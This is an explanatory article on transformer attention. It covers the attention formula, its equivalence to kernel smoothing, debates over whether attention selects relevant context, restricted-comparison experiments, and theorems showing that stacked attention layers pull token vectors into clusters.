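# Transformer attention as soft clustering by similarity, and whether it selects relevant context

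## What an attention head computes and what the dispute is about

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Its best-known operation, attention, carries information from one position in the sequence to another. The rest of the network processes each position separately, so attention is the only way information about a word's context can reach that word's position.

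People usually describe attention as the way a model picks out the parts of its context that matter for the current word. Sceptics reply that attention only averages vectors, weighting each by its similarity to another vector, and that averaging is not the same as selecting. These descriptions seem to conflict, but nobody disputes the formula.

### From token vectors to a weighted average

A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or patches of an image. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model represents each token by a list of numbers, its token vector, which had 512 entries in the original transformer. At first the vector encodes which token it is and its position in the sequence. Each layer then changes the vector, so that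 the one for "bank" can come to include information about a river mentioned earlier.

A layer contains several attention heads, eight in the original transformer, which run in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, which are grids of numbers that training adjusts. It multiplies each token vector by three of these matrices separately to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The names come from information retrieval. *A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025) explains them with a restaurant search, where the text in the search bar is the query, the descriptions and ratings on file are the keys, and the restaurants returned are the values. Unlike a search engine, which returns a list of results, an attention head returns a blend of all the values.

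To update token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides this number by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, and the outcome is the attention score, qᵢ · kⱼ / √d. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and sums. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole procedure fits on one line:

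Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With the 64-entry keys of the original model, raw scores would typically be about 8 away from zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny, which would hinder training.

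Suppose a query's scores against three keys are 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the weights for these scores and for the same scores multiplied by five.

| Token | Score | Weight | Score × 5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 10 | 0.993 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 5 | 0.007 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.00005 |

The same operation gives a broad mixture in one case and very nearly a copy of token A's value in the other. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, and the weights depend only on the gaps between them. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the ratio of two weights by about 2.718. Larger entries in the query and key matrices widen the gaps, so training controls how concentrated a head's weights are.

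Token C still gets about one part in 22,000 of the weight. No finite score gives a weight of exactly zero, because e raised to any finite power is positive, though a computer with limited precision may round the result to zero. Exact zeros come from the causal mask, which models that generate text from left to right apply before softmax. The mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The mask does exclude tokens, but only by position, so it also removes later tokens that would be useful.

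### What sets the weights and what gets moved

A head does two jobs, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the formula to separate them. The first job is to set how much token i takes from token j. Queries and keys matter only through their dot product, so the query and key matrices always act together as a single product, the QK matrix, which fixes how any two token vectors score against each other. The second job is to set what token i takes. The value matrix produces the vectors that the head averages, and an output matrix converts the average back to the length of a token vector. These two matrices also merge into one, the value-output matrix.

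The layer sums the results of all its heads, and a residual connection adds that sum to the token's existing vector.

This two-part design causes a small defect in the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed. A head may use an earlier "keep" to raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK matrix lets "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its value-output matrix makes "keep" favour "mind" and "bay". The value of "keep" is the same whichever word attends to it, so the head also has to raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights. The separation matters to the dispute because an attention weight measures how much of a token's value enters the average, but not whether that value does anything useful.

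### Similarity, learned match and relevance

Token similarity is the closeness of two token vectors as they stand, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Unless the QK matrix is very simple, an attention score instead measures a learned match, which can be high even for two quite dissimilar vectors. For example, the token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is zero. If the head's QK matrix has a 3 in the first row and second column and zeros elsewhere, then, ignoring scaling, the first token's query scores 3 against the second token and 0 against itself. The second token's query scores 0 against the first.

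Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, examined one way real models can depart from plain similarity by measuring how symmetric their QK matrices are. With a symmetric matrix, token i scores against token j exactly as j scores against i, as it would with ordinary resemblance. Across many published models, the matrices were more symmetric in encoder-only models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words from both sides, than in decoder-only models such as GPT, LLaMA 3 and Mistral, which learn to predict the next token. The decoder-only matrices instead had a few columns with unusually large entries, so a few coordinates of the context token strongly influence the score. The same contrast appeared when Saponati and colleagues trained 12-layer models of both kinds from scratch. "Similarity" is therefore a loose word for what the heads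 compute in GPT-type text generators. It would be loose even with full symmetry, since a symmetric matrix can still ignore most of what two vectors have in common.

Relevance, by contrast, is how useful a context token is for the correct output. One pattern that Elhage and colleagues found in their models links an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" to the continuation "nes", as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. "Israel" and "K" hardly resemble each other, but the head has learned to match them, and the match is useful because "Israel" makes the right continuation more likely.

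Selection means using some context tokens and excluding others *because of* their relevance, which requires more than a useful match. The same small models contained heads that strongly preferred a fixed position, such as the current token or the one before it. Such a head often brings in something helpful, since neighbouring words tend to matter, but relevance does not affect where its weights fall in a given sentence.

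### How the operation came to be called attention

The name "attention" is older than the transformer. Gundersen traces it to image-processing networks from 2010 to 2014, and from there to *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014). Translation networks then encoded the whole source sentence as a single vector of fixed length, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau's model instead computed a new weighted sum of the source-word vectors for each word it produced. A small neural network, rather than a dot product, computed the scores, and softmax converted them into weights. On English-to-French translation, the model reached 26.75 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations, compared with 17.82 for a similar model without the mechanism.

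Bahdanau and colleagues presented this mainly as a kind of search and, as Gundersen points out, barely used the word "attention". They wrote that the decoder "decides parts of the source sentence to pay attention to", and in their conclusion that the model can "focus only on information relevant" to the next word. The word "only" is too strong, because their formula gives every source word a positive weight. It also doesn't fit one of their best examples. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", a system has to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and it can't do that from "the" alone. They credited the model's success to weights that spread over both words, so the blending itself was useful here.

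Vaswani and colleagues defined the output more cautiously, as a "weighted sum of the values", with weights from a "compatibility function" of query and key. They acknowledged that averaging over positions reduces the model's "effective resolution", and proposed multiple heads as a remedy. They made claims about meaning only after inspecting trained heads, many of which seemed to follow the syntax and semantics of the sentence. Later introductions often make that observation part of the definition. Millière and Buckner, for instance, write in a diagram caption that the attention score "quantifies the relevance or importance of each token". The formula does not guarantee this, though it may be true of a particular trained head.

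### Four claims and a missing premise

The bluntest statement of the sceptical side comes from Shalizi (2023), in the online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*. He calls the name "at best a joke", because human attention is selective, whereas this operation gives some weight to every available vector and goes by similarity alone. In his view it is a form of kernel smoothing, an averaging method that statisticians have used since the 1960s. His version of the formula includes the two learned matrices, and he notes that their product need not be symmetric, so his "similarity" already covers learned matches. Shalizi also grants that the diagnosis takes nothing away from the engineering achievement. It is a short step from his remarks to a much stronger conclusion, and the argument for that conclusion has four parts:

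1. The similarity claim: attention weights come from similarity between tokens.
2. The averaging claim: a head's output is a weighted average that excludes no unmasked token.
3. The grouping claim: stacked attention layers draw token vectors together into groups, a soft clustering in which a token can belong to several groups by degrees.
4. The no-selection claim: therefore nothing in the model selects relevant context.

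The averaging claim is true by construction. The similarity claim is true if "similarity" means learned match, but false as a general statement about token similarity. The grouping claim is about what happens over many layers, so the formula for a single head is not enough to settle it.

The no-selection claim does not follow from the first three, even if all of them are true. Suppose one token in a context of 100 carries a mark in its vector showing that it is the one to copy. A head whose QK matrix responds to that mark could give the marked token a score of 10 and the others 0, so that the marked token receives more than 99.5 per cent of the weight. This head still averages by learned match and excludes nothing, and a stack of such layers could still group tokens, but the head's output comes mostly from the token it needs to copy.

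Millière and Buckner call the faulty step the "Redescription Fallacy". Someone commits it by arguing that a system cannot have some capacity because a more mundane description of how it works is also true. They point out that a piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. Such an argument is valid only with evidence that a system of that kind inherently cannot have the capacity. For attention, the missing premise would be that a network built from heads that average values by match score can never make its output depend on the relevant tokens while leaving the others with negligible influence, whatever matrices training finds.

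The head with the marked token is an easy counterexample to that premise. A sceptic could answer by defining selection so strictly that a head fails to select if it gives any weight above zero to the tokens it should exclude. The no-selection claim would then be true of unmasked tokens in every softmax head, but only because of how selection was defined, and it would have no bearing on how well a model uses its context.

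A better reply is that averaging makes selection harder in long contexts. If the same head attends to 100,000 tokens, still scoring the marked token 10 and every other token 0, the marked token's share drops to about 18 per cent. To keep its share constant, the gap in scores has to grow with the logarithm of the context length. The example also assumes that the relevant token is already marked. In real text no token is, so earlier layers have to compute a substitute for the mark, and nothing in the architecture ensures that training will find a good one.

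The claim that attention doesn't select relevant context therefore has to be tested on trained models, which is how Millière and Buckner think most such disputes should be settled. The informative cases are those where a context token closely resembles the current one but is useless, or holds the answer without resembling the current one at all.

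## Attention rewritten as a kernel smoother

Shalizi's claim that attention is a form of kernel smoothing is easy to check, because the formula for each method fits on one line. Comparing the formulas also shows when an attention weight measures closeness, and so how accurate it is to say that a head clusters tokens.

### The estimator of 1964

Take a set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ with known outputs y₁, …, yₙ, and a new input x₀ whose output nobody knows. The simplest guess, Shalizi explains, is to find the known input most similar to x₀ and report its output. Averaging over several neighbours uses more of the data, but a close neighbour then counts no more than a distant one. In 1964 E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey S. Watson independently proposed averaging all the outputs and weighting each by a kernel, a non-negative function K that measures how similar its input is to the new one:

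f(x₀) = Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) yᵢ / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x₀)

*Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example in which the known inputs 2 and 5 have outputs 10 and 20, and the new input is 4. An exact lookup would find nothing. With the kernel exp(−(x − x₀)²), input 2 gets about 5 per cent of the weight and input 5 about 95 per cent, so the estimate is roughly 19.5.

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x₀‖² / 2σ²), where ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between the two inputs and the bandwidth σ sets how fast the weight falls off. The same chapter fits this smoother to 40 noisy points scattered around a known curve. At σ = 0.1 the estimate follows the noise in individual points, and at σ = 2 it flattens towards a horizontal line. At σ = 0.5 it stays close to the true curve except near the ends.

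Every part of the estimator has a counterpart in an attention head:

| Kernel smoother | Attention head |
|---|---|
| New input x₀ | Query of the token that the head is updating |
| Known inputs xᵢ | Keys of the tokens in the context |
| Known outputs yᵢ | Values of those tokens |
| Kernel K(xᵢ, x₀) | exp(q · kᵢ / √d) |
| Division by the sum of the kernels | Normalisation in softmax |
| Bandwidth σ | Overall size of the scores: larger scores act like a narrower bandwidth |

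Conversely, any smoother whose kernel K is always positive is softmax attention with log K as its score. Recent papers treat this equivalence as background. For example, *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) covers it in an appendix.

The statistical guarantee for kernel smoothing doesn't carry over to attention. A statistician uses a kernel smoother to estimate a function from observed outputs. Under suitable conditions, the estimate converges to the true average output as the data grow and the bandwidth shrinks. An attention head has no observed outputs. It uses a learned matrix to compute its values from the same token vectors that supply its keys, and training shapes the kernel as well. The quality of the resulting average depends on the training.

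### The kernels that Tsai and colleagues compared

Shalizi worked out the connection between attention and kernel smoothing independently in 2023, then found that others had done so earlier. He credits Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, with what seems to be the first published statement of it. They wrote attention as a smoother with interchangeable parts, including the kernel, the function that produces the values, and a filter, such as the causal mask, that determines which tokens a query can reach.

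They then swapped the kernel in two tasks, German-to-English translation and next-word prediction on the WikiText-103 dataset. For each kernel, they trained one version with separate query and key matrices and one with a single shared matrix, which makes the kernel symmetric. They measured next-word prediction by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the words that actually come next.

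| Kernel | BLEU, separate | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Did not converge | Did not converge | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential (standard) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

The linear kernel can take negative values, which a smoother doesn't allow, and Tsai and colleagues attribute its failure to this. The Gaussian kernel, which measures distance, did about as well as the standard one. Sharing one matrix between queries and keys made hardly any difference. Tsai and colleagues also built a variant with one symmetric kernel for content and another for position. It scored 34.71 BLEU and a perplexity of 24.28, with a third fewer attention parameters than the strongest language model they compared it with.

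These results support the similarity claim more than one might expect. However, even a shared matrix is learned, so training still determines which similarities matter.

In strict mathematical usage, a kernel must be symmetric and positive semi-definite, which makes it behave like an inner product. Tsai and colleagues note in a footnote that the standard attention kernel need not be either. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric indefinite kernel, so neither condition has to hold. Describing attention as a kernel smoother therefore establishes that it computes a weighted average, but not what the weights respond to.

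### When a dot product measures closeness

The link between dot products and distance comes from expanding a square:

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q · k

Solving for q · k and taking exponentials gives

exp(q · k) = exp(‖q‖² / 2) × exp(‖k‖² / 2) × exp(−‖q − k‖² / 2)

The last factor is a Gaussian kernel of the distance between query and key. The first depends only on the query, so it appears in every term of the numerator and denominator and cancels. The middle factor depends on the key's length, which differs from key to key, so it stays. Restoring the division by √d changes the kernel's bandwidth to σ² = √d, so σ is about 2.8 for 64-dimensional keys.

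If all the keys have the same length, the middle factor cancels too and attention is exactly a Gaussian smoother. *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (2026) and *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) both make this connection for queries and keys of length one. The queries don't need to have length one, since their factor cancels whatever their length.

When keys have equal length, attention is soft clustering in a precise sense. It matches a Gaussian mixture, a standard statistical model in which each point comes from one of several bell-shaped clouds. The query is the point, each key is the centre of a cloud, and all clouds are equally common. Each attention weight is then exactly the probability that the key's cloud produced the query. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, develops this probabilistic reading, in which the head's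 output is a Bayesian estimate of the value. He also warns that such an estimate can be optimal in squared error and still lack information needed to predict the next token, so even a perfect soft clustering would not settle whether attention selects relevant context.

When keys differ in length, attention can give more weight to a key that is farther from the query. Without scaling, the query (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with an identical key and 3 with the key (3, 0), so the longer key gets more weight.

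| | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|
| Key vector | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Squared distance from the query | 0 | 4 |
| Weight under a Gaussian kernel | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Dot product with the query | 1 | 3 |
| Attention weight | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The head gives most of its weight to the key that lies further away. This still fits a Gaussian mixture, but only if we treat B's cloud as about 55 times as common as A's because B's key is longer. The case also conflicts with Shalizi's own definition of a kernel, which requires it to be greatest when its two inputs are equal. The first kernel he offers for vectors, exp(u · v), doesn't meet that requirement.

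Adding the same vector to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged. *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms* (2026) treats this as a spare degree of freedom in compressing long contexts. In the example, subtracting (2, 0) from both keys turns them into (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which are equally long. The attention weights are still 0.12 and 0.88, but the query now coincides with B, and a Gaussian kernel gives the same weights. The shift changes the nearest key from A to B without changing how the head behaves. When there are many more keys than dimensions, usually no single shift makes all the keys equally long.

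Even in the favourable case, attention differs from ordinary soft clustering, which summarises many points by a few shared centres. In attention, every token in the context supplies its own centre, so a context of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 clusters. A single head computes degrees of membership but does not group the tokens, and groups can form only if the tokens' representations change.

### From one update to a clustering algorithm

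Mean shift is a clustering method that moves the points. The version closest to attention repeatedly replaces every point with a Gaussian-weighted mean of all the points, which pulls each one towards a denser region. Points that end up in the same place form a cluster. If a head used the token vectors themselves as queries, keys and values, and those vectors all had the same length, its output for each token would be the result of one mean-shift step.

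An ordinary head differs from this in two ways. Its value-output matrix transforms the average, and the residual connection adds the result to the old token vector instead of replacing it. Determining what such updates do over many layers is harder and requires a theorem about the whole stack.

A network can also be designed to cluster. The k-means problem is to find k centres such that points lie close to their nearest centre. The usual approach, Lloyd's algorithm, repeatedly assigns every point to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. *Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms* (Clarkson, Horesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that performs exactly one iteration of Lloyd's algorithm per layer.

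Each point's token holds its coordinates and k empty slots for a cluster label. First, each point attends to the centres, with negative squared distance as the score. Clarkson and colleagues scale the scores up without limit, so all the weight goes to the nearest centre and the point copies that centre's label. Then each centre attends to the points that carry its label and takes their mean. Additional heads subtract the old labels and centres, which the residual connection would otherwise preserve.

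A second version uses ordinary dot products and stores squared lengths as extra entries to cancel the key-length factor, which would otherwise favour long keys. For a point x and a centre c, the head forms the query (x, ‖x‖², −½) and the key (c, −½, ‖c‖²). Their dot product is x · c − ½‖x‖² − ½‖c‖², which equals −½‖x − c‖². A feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) recomputes the squared lengths after the centres move.

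The construction proves that attention can run Lloyd's algorithm, a textbook clustering method, but it is very weak evidence about what trained language models do. Clarkson and colleagues chose the weights by hand and supplied special tokens for the centres. Their proof also relies on infinitely large scores, although a large finite scaling reproduced ten iterations of the algorithm in a numerical test with 10,000 points.

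They also trained a one-layer version, with ordinary softmax, on clustering tasks and applied it repeatedly to 320 new tasks. It beat Lloyd's algorithm, with an average log error of about 5 against 5.25. The learned weights updated the centres differently from the hand-built ones, so even training directly on clustering did not reproduce the construction. Language models are trained to predict text, which does not directly reward either solution.

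In its second step, the algorithm finds each centre's members by their label, whatever their coordinates. The transformer that clusters therefore contains a head that selects tokens by a label an earlier head wrote into them, much like the head that copies the one marked token in a context of 100.

### Models with a restricted comparison

If attention only averaged tokens by similarity, removing the learned queries and keys should barely reduce performance. Two 2026 studies come close to testing this.

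Kundu, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Projection-Free Transformers via Gaussian Kernel Attention*, removed the query, key and value matrices. Each head takes its own slice of the normalised token vectors, compares the slices by distance with a Gaussian kernel, and averages them. The comparison has one learned parameter per head, the kernel's bandwidth, and the smallest model has 36 of these in total. The averaging is exactly the mean-shift step, though Kundu and colleagues don't use that name. A learned output matrix and a residual connection follow it.

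On ImageNet, where a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, accuracy fell from 72.2 to 71.54 per cent in the smallest model, from 79.8 to 78.23 in the middle one and from 81.8 to 80.3 in the largest. These losses are small for models without any learned comparison, but they slightly understate the value of queries and keys. When Kundu and colleagues removed only the value matrix from the smallest model, accuracy rose to 73.5 per cent. Removing the query and key matrices as well, and switching to the Gaussian kernel, then lowered accuracy by about two points.

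Their restricted language model did worse than the standard one, at 0.819 bits per byte against 0.788 (lower is better). It also had fewer parameters (378 million against 896 million) and trained on fewer tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from removing the matrices. Among individual tasks, the score dropped most on LAMBADA, from 0.363 to 0.275. LAMBADA asks for a word that depends on the wider passage, so one would expect a drop there if learned matches help a model find things in its context. But the restricted model scored better on two other tasks, and Kundu and colleagues did not run the long-context tasks on it.

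In an attention head that weights tokens with a distance kernel, each token is at distance zero from itself. However the head is trained, no other token can get more weight than the token itself, so none can get more than half the total weight. The head therefore can't output anything close to a copy of another token's value alone.

Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, kept learned matrices but forced some to be identical. The language models in the table had about 300 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens. The other two columns give the accuracy of much smaller networks, averaged over several configurations.

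| Version | Reversing a list of digits | CIFAR-10 images | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate query, key and value | 0.529 | 0.700 | 5.11 |
| Key = value | 0.510 | 0.694 | 5.27 |
| Query = key | 0.475 | 0.715 | 5.36 |
| All three identical | 0.295 | 0.715 | 6.41 |

On images, the symmetric versions perform slightly better, if at all. On text, making the query and key identical raised perplexity by 4.9 per cent, while making the key and value identical, which still lets the query and key differ, raised it by 3.1 per cent. Using a single matrix for query, key and value raised it by 25.4 per cent. Kayyam and colleagues also trained models with 1.2 billion parameters but left out the versions with identical queries and keys, so it is unclear whether their perplexity penalty grows with model size.

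They attribute the losses to a lack of direction, since a symmetric comparison cannot make token j relevant to token i without also making i relevant to j. This can't fully explain the loss on the list task, because reversal is itself symmetric. The first position requires the last digit, and the last position requires the first. A better explanation, which they mention elsewhere, is that each token attends strongly to itself when queries and keys are identical. In such a head, two different tokens cannot both score each other higher than themselves, since q₁ · q₂ would then exceed both ‖q₁‖² and ‖q₂‖², and no dot product can exceed the product of the two lengths. Reversing a list in one step requires pairs of tokens to score each other in exactly this way. In the language models, the causal mask already supplies a direction, which may be one reason the loss on text was modest.

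The two studies and the older results of Tsai and colleagues show that similarity-based averaging can do much of what attention does, but they don't show that standard models work this way. In the standard models of Kayyam and colleagues, the query matrices stayed fairly distinct from the key matrices, with an average cosine of 0.42, compared with 0.73 between key and value matrices. The restricted networks were also trained under their restriction from the start, so earlier layers could learn to place useful tokens close together. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so if only a few predictions depend on finding one particular item far back in the text, a model can fail at most of them and still score almost as well.

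### Shalizi's case against the name

Shalizi calls the name "attention" a "wishful mnemonic", a phrase from McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* defines this as the habit of calling parts of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that they do what the words mean. Shalizi had read Vaswani and colleagues several times and could follow the mathematics, but he couldn't grasp what "attention" was for until he recognised it as a kernel smoother. He warns that his notebook records him working out what he thinks and carries no authority. His objections are still worth testing because they are unusually specific.

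The first is that human attention selects, while the formula gives some weight to every available vector. One reply is that the weights can be so uneven that this difference hardly matters, as in the earlier table with its scores multiplied by five.

Trained models concentrate their attention weights. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that most of the stored keys and values in a large language model receive negligible attention. Its system computes attention over only a small subset of them. In tests on LLaMA, Qwen and GLM models, it kept accuracy close to full attention, and it remained effective on contexts of more than 128,000 tokens. If a model can skip most of its context tokens at a given step, the tiny weights on those tokens can't matter much.

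This answers the complaint about exclusion but not the one about selection. Gao and colleagues keep a window of recent tokens as one shortcut, because much of the weight falls there. That weight, like the weight in heads that prefer a fixed position, does not reflect relevance.

*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* shows that kernels that drop to zero beyond some distance correspond to sparse forms of attention, in which many tokens get no weight. Such a head excludes those tokens completely, but it still only averages by closeness. Shalizi's first objection therefore overemphasizes whether every vector gets some weight, which is a detail of the kernel.

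His second, more fundamental objection is that what a person attends to also depends on "the current state of the organism", whereas here only the similarity between the new point and the available points counts. This is an accurate description of Nadaraya and Watson's method, in which the new input comes from outside and the kernel treats it the same way whatever the purpose of the estimate.

In a transformer, however, the new point is part of the model's current state. A head computes the query from the token vector at its own layer, after earlier layers have added information from the preceding text to that vector. The same word can therefore produce different queries in two prompts, and an instruction at the start of a prompt can change what a head matches thousands of tokens later. Dive into Deep Learning gives a similar reason for using learned queries and keys: a fixed kernel applies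 one notion of distance to everything, while the subject of a verb may be several tokens back.

Shalizi could accept all this and still object to the word "attention". The model's state is a function of the text so far, not of anything like hunger or fatigue, and the matrices don't change while the model runs. He sees more promise in Mamba, an alternative architecture with a persistent state that its input keeps modifying, and describes its motivation as getting "some actual selectivity (unlike 'attention')". But his objection doesn't show that a transformer's use of context cannot depend on what the model is currently doing, because it describes one head in isolation, and the state affects that head through the query, which the rest of the network computes.

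In the same notebook, he wrote that a language model has no mechanism for cross-reference between parts of its input, and that self-attention only imitates it. In January 2024, after readers objected, he added that he may have underestimated "the capacity of attention to pull off cross-reference".

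## The theorem that attention layers pull tokens into clusters

*A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) models token vectors passing through many attention layers as particles moving on a sphere. Depth in the network is time, and attention supplies the force between the particles. Under broad conditions, all the particles eventually converge to a single point, though they may first spend a very long time in several separate clusters.

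### Tokens on a sphere

Transformers rescale their token vectors to stop them from growing without limit. The usual method divides each vector by its length and then multiplies each entry by a trained factor. Geshkovski and colleagues drop the trained factors, so every token vector has length one and lies on the unit sphere. This simplification changes little in ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer, because its trained factors are nearly all equal.

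Depth can stand for time because the residual connection adds each layer's update to the old token vector, just as a moving object's new position is its old position plus its velocity times the time elapsed. If the steps become infinitely small, the tokens move smoothly, and token i has the velocity

dxᵢ/dt = P(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V xⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = exp(β Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β Qxᵢ · Kxₖ)

Here Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices, and the wᵢⱼ are ordinary attention weights. P removes the part of the pull that points straight into or out of the sphere, so the token moves along the surface. β controls how concentrated the weights are. In a real model, β reflects the division by √d and the size of the query and key matrices.

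Most of the theorems assume that Q, K and V are the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The attention score is then β times the cosine between two token vectors, so the similarity claim is true by assumption. The model has one head, the same weights at every depth, no causal mask and no feed-forward layers.

### The two-token case

Suppose there are only two tokens, at an angle θ. Each gives weight w to the other and 1 − w to itself. A token's pull towards itself points straight out of the sphere, so P removes it. The pull towards the other token has strength w, and a share sin θ of it runs along the surface. Both tokens move, so the angle shrinks at twice that speed:

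dθ/dt = −2w sin θ, with w = exp(β cos θ) / (exp β + exp(β cos θ))

The table gives the speed of approach in radians per unit of time.

| Angle between the tokens | β = 1 | β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.54 | 0.00025 |
| 60° | 0.65 | 0.019 |
| 30° | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.16 |

One unit of time corresponds roughly to one layer. When the two tokens are at right angles, the angle between them shrinks by about 31 degrees per layer if β is 1 and by about 0.014 degrees if β is 9. Shrinking it from 90 degrees to 10 takes about 3 units of time if β is 1 and about 465 if β is 9, while the largest GPT-2 model has 48 layers.

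With β at 9, tokens 30 degrees apart approach each other more than 900 times as fast as tokens at right angles. Separate clusters form and last because nearby tokens merge quickly and distant ones barely move toward each other. The same numbers apply to two tight clusters of equal size, because the number of tokens per cluster cancels out of w.

Clusters last, however, only if they are few and far apart. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, and for n tokens that start at exact right angles, Geshkovski and colleagues derived one equation for the angle between every pair. With 1,000 tokens and β = 9, the equation predicts that all the tokens will be within 10 degrees of each other after about 23 units of time instead of 465. Each token at first puts almost nine-tenths of its attention weight on itself, but the other 999 all pull it partly in the same direction.

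### Collapse to a single point

The central theorem covers the identity-matrix model with at least two tokens, at least three dimensions and any β from zero upwards. From almost every starting position, all tokens converge to one point. The exceptions, such as two exactly opposite tokens, have probability zero if the starting positions are random. Mathematicians who study synchronisation had already proved this result, but Geshkovski and colleagues learned of it only after the first version of their paper, which proved it for small and for large β. The theorem doesn't apply to tokens on a circle, and a gap remained in that case until recently. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025), a survey by one of the main contributors to this work, reports that a later proof closed the gap.

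The argument uses a quantity called the interaction energy:

E = (1 / 2βn²) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ)

The energy is larger when tokens are closer together and is highest when they all coincide. Attention in this model can only raise the energy, so the tokens must settle where it stops rising. Every such arrangement except full collapse is a saddle, where some small shifts of the tokens would raise the energy further. Tokens that start at random positions have zero probability of ending at a saddle.

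A second theorem matters more for the dispute about selection because it allows any query and key matrices. It keeps the value matrix at the identity and assumes that all tokens start in one hemisphere. The tokens then converge to a single point exponentially fast, though the guaranteed rate is tiny when β is large. The token farthest from the centre of the hemisphere can never move further out, because every attention weight is positive and the other tokens pulling on it are at least as close to the centre. The spread of the tokens therefore shrinks to zero.

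Random tokens are certain to all lie in one hemisphere if there are no more tokens than dimensions. With twice as many tokens as dimensions, the chance that they do is one half.

The proof requires only that no weight is zero, so the tokens collapse whether or not the head weights them by similarity. A head that puts 99.5 per cent of its weight on one marked token would also collapse the tokens if the model applied it forever with an identity value matrix. The tiny remaining weights make no practical difference within one layer, but they determine the outcome after infinitely many. A head can therefore select tokens and still cause this kind of grouping.

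### Temporary clusters

When Geshkovski and colleagues simulated random tokens on a circle, the tokens formed two clusters when β was 4 and three when β was 9, and the clusters lasted for a while before merging. Their paper left a proof of this behaviour as an open problem, and Rigollet describes the later solution. If tokens start in well-separated groups, each group contracts to a tight cluster within a time proportional to β. The clusters persist for a time that grows exponentially with β, then merge one pair at a time, starting with the closest. The energy rises in sudden jumps separated by long flat stretches. The number of clusters in the first long-lived stage grows roughly with the square root of β.

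*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, a 2026 paper on a closely related model, shows that clusters stay apart if tokens resemble their own cluster more than any other by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. Attention between clusters then falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

A head without learned matrices can perform one step of mean shift, and Rigollet shows that the identity-matrix model is exactly mean shift in continuous time, restricted to a sphere. This model therefore literally clusters tokens. The clustering is soft because every token has some influence on every other, but the clusters are as distinct as those of any ordinary clustering method.

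The speed of the final collapse also depends on where the architecture normalises token vectors. GPT and LLaMA normalise them before attention rather than after it, so the vectors in the residual stream (the running sum that each layer adds to) can grow longer, and a given update then turns them less. In a symmetric version of the model, the gap between the tokens' cosine and 1 shrinks like 1/t² with this arrangement and like e^(−2t) when normalisation comes after attention. Ignoring constants, the gap after 24 units of time is about 0.002 in the first case and about 10⁻²¹ in the second.

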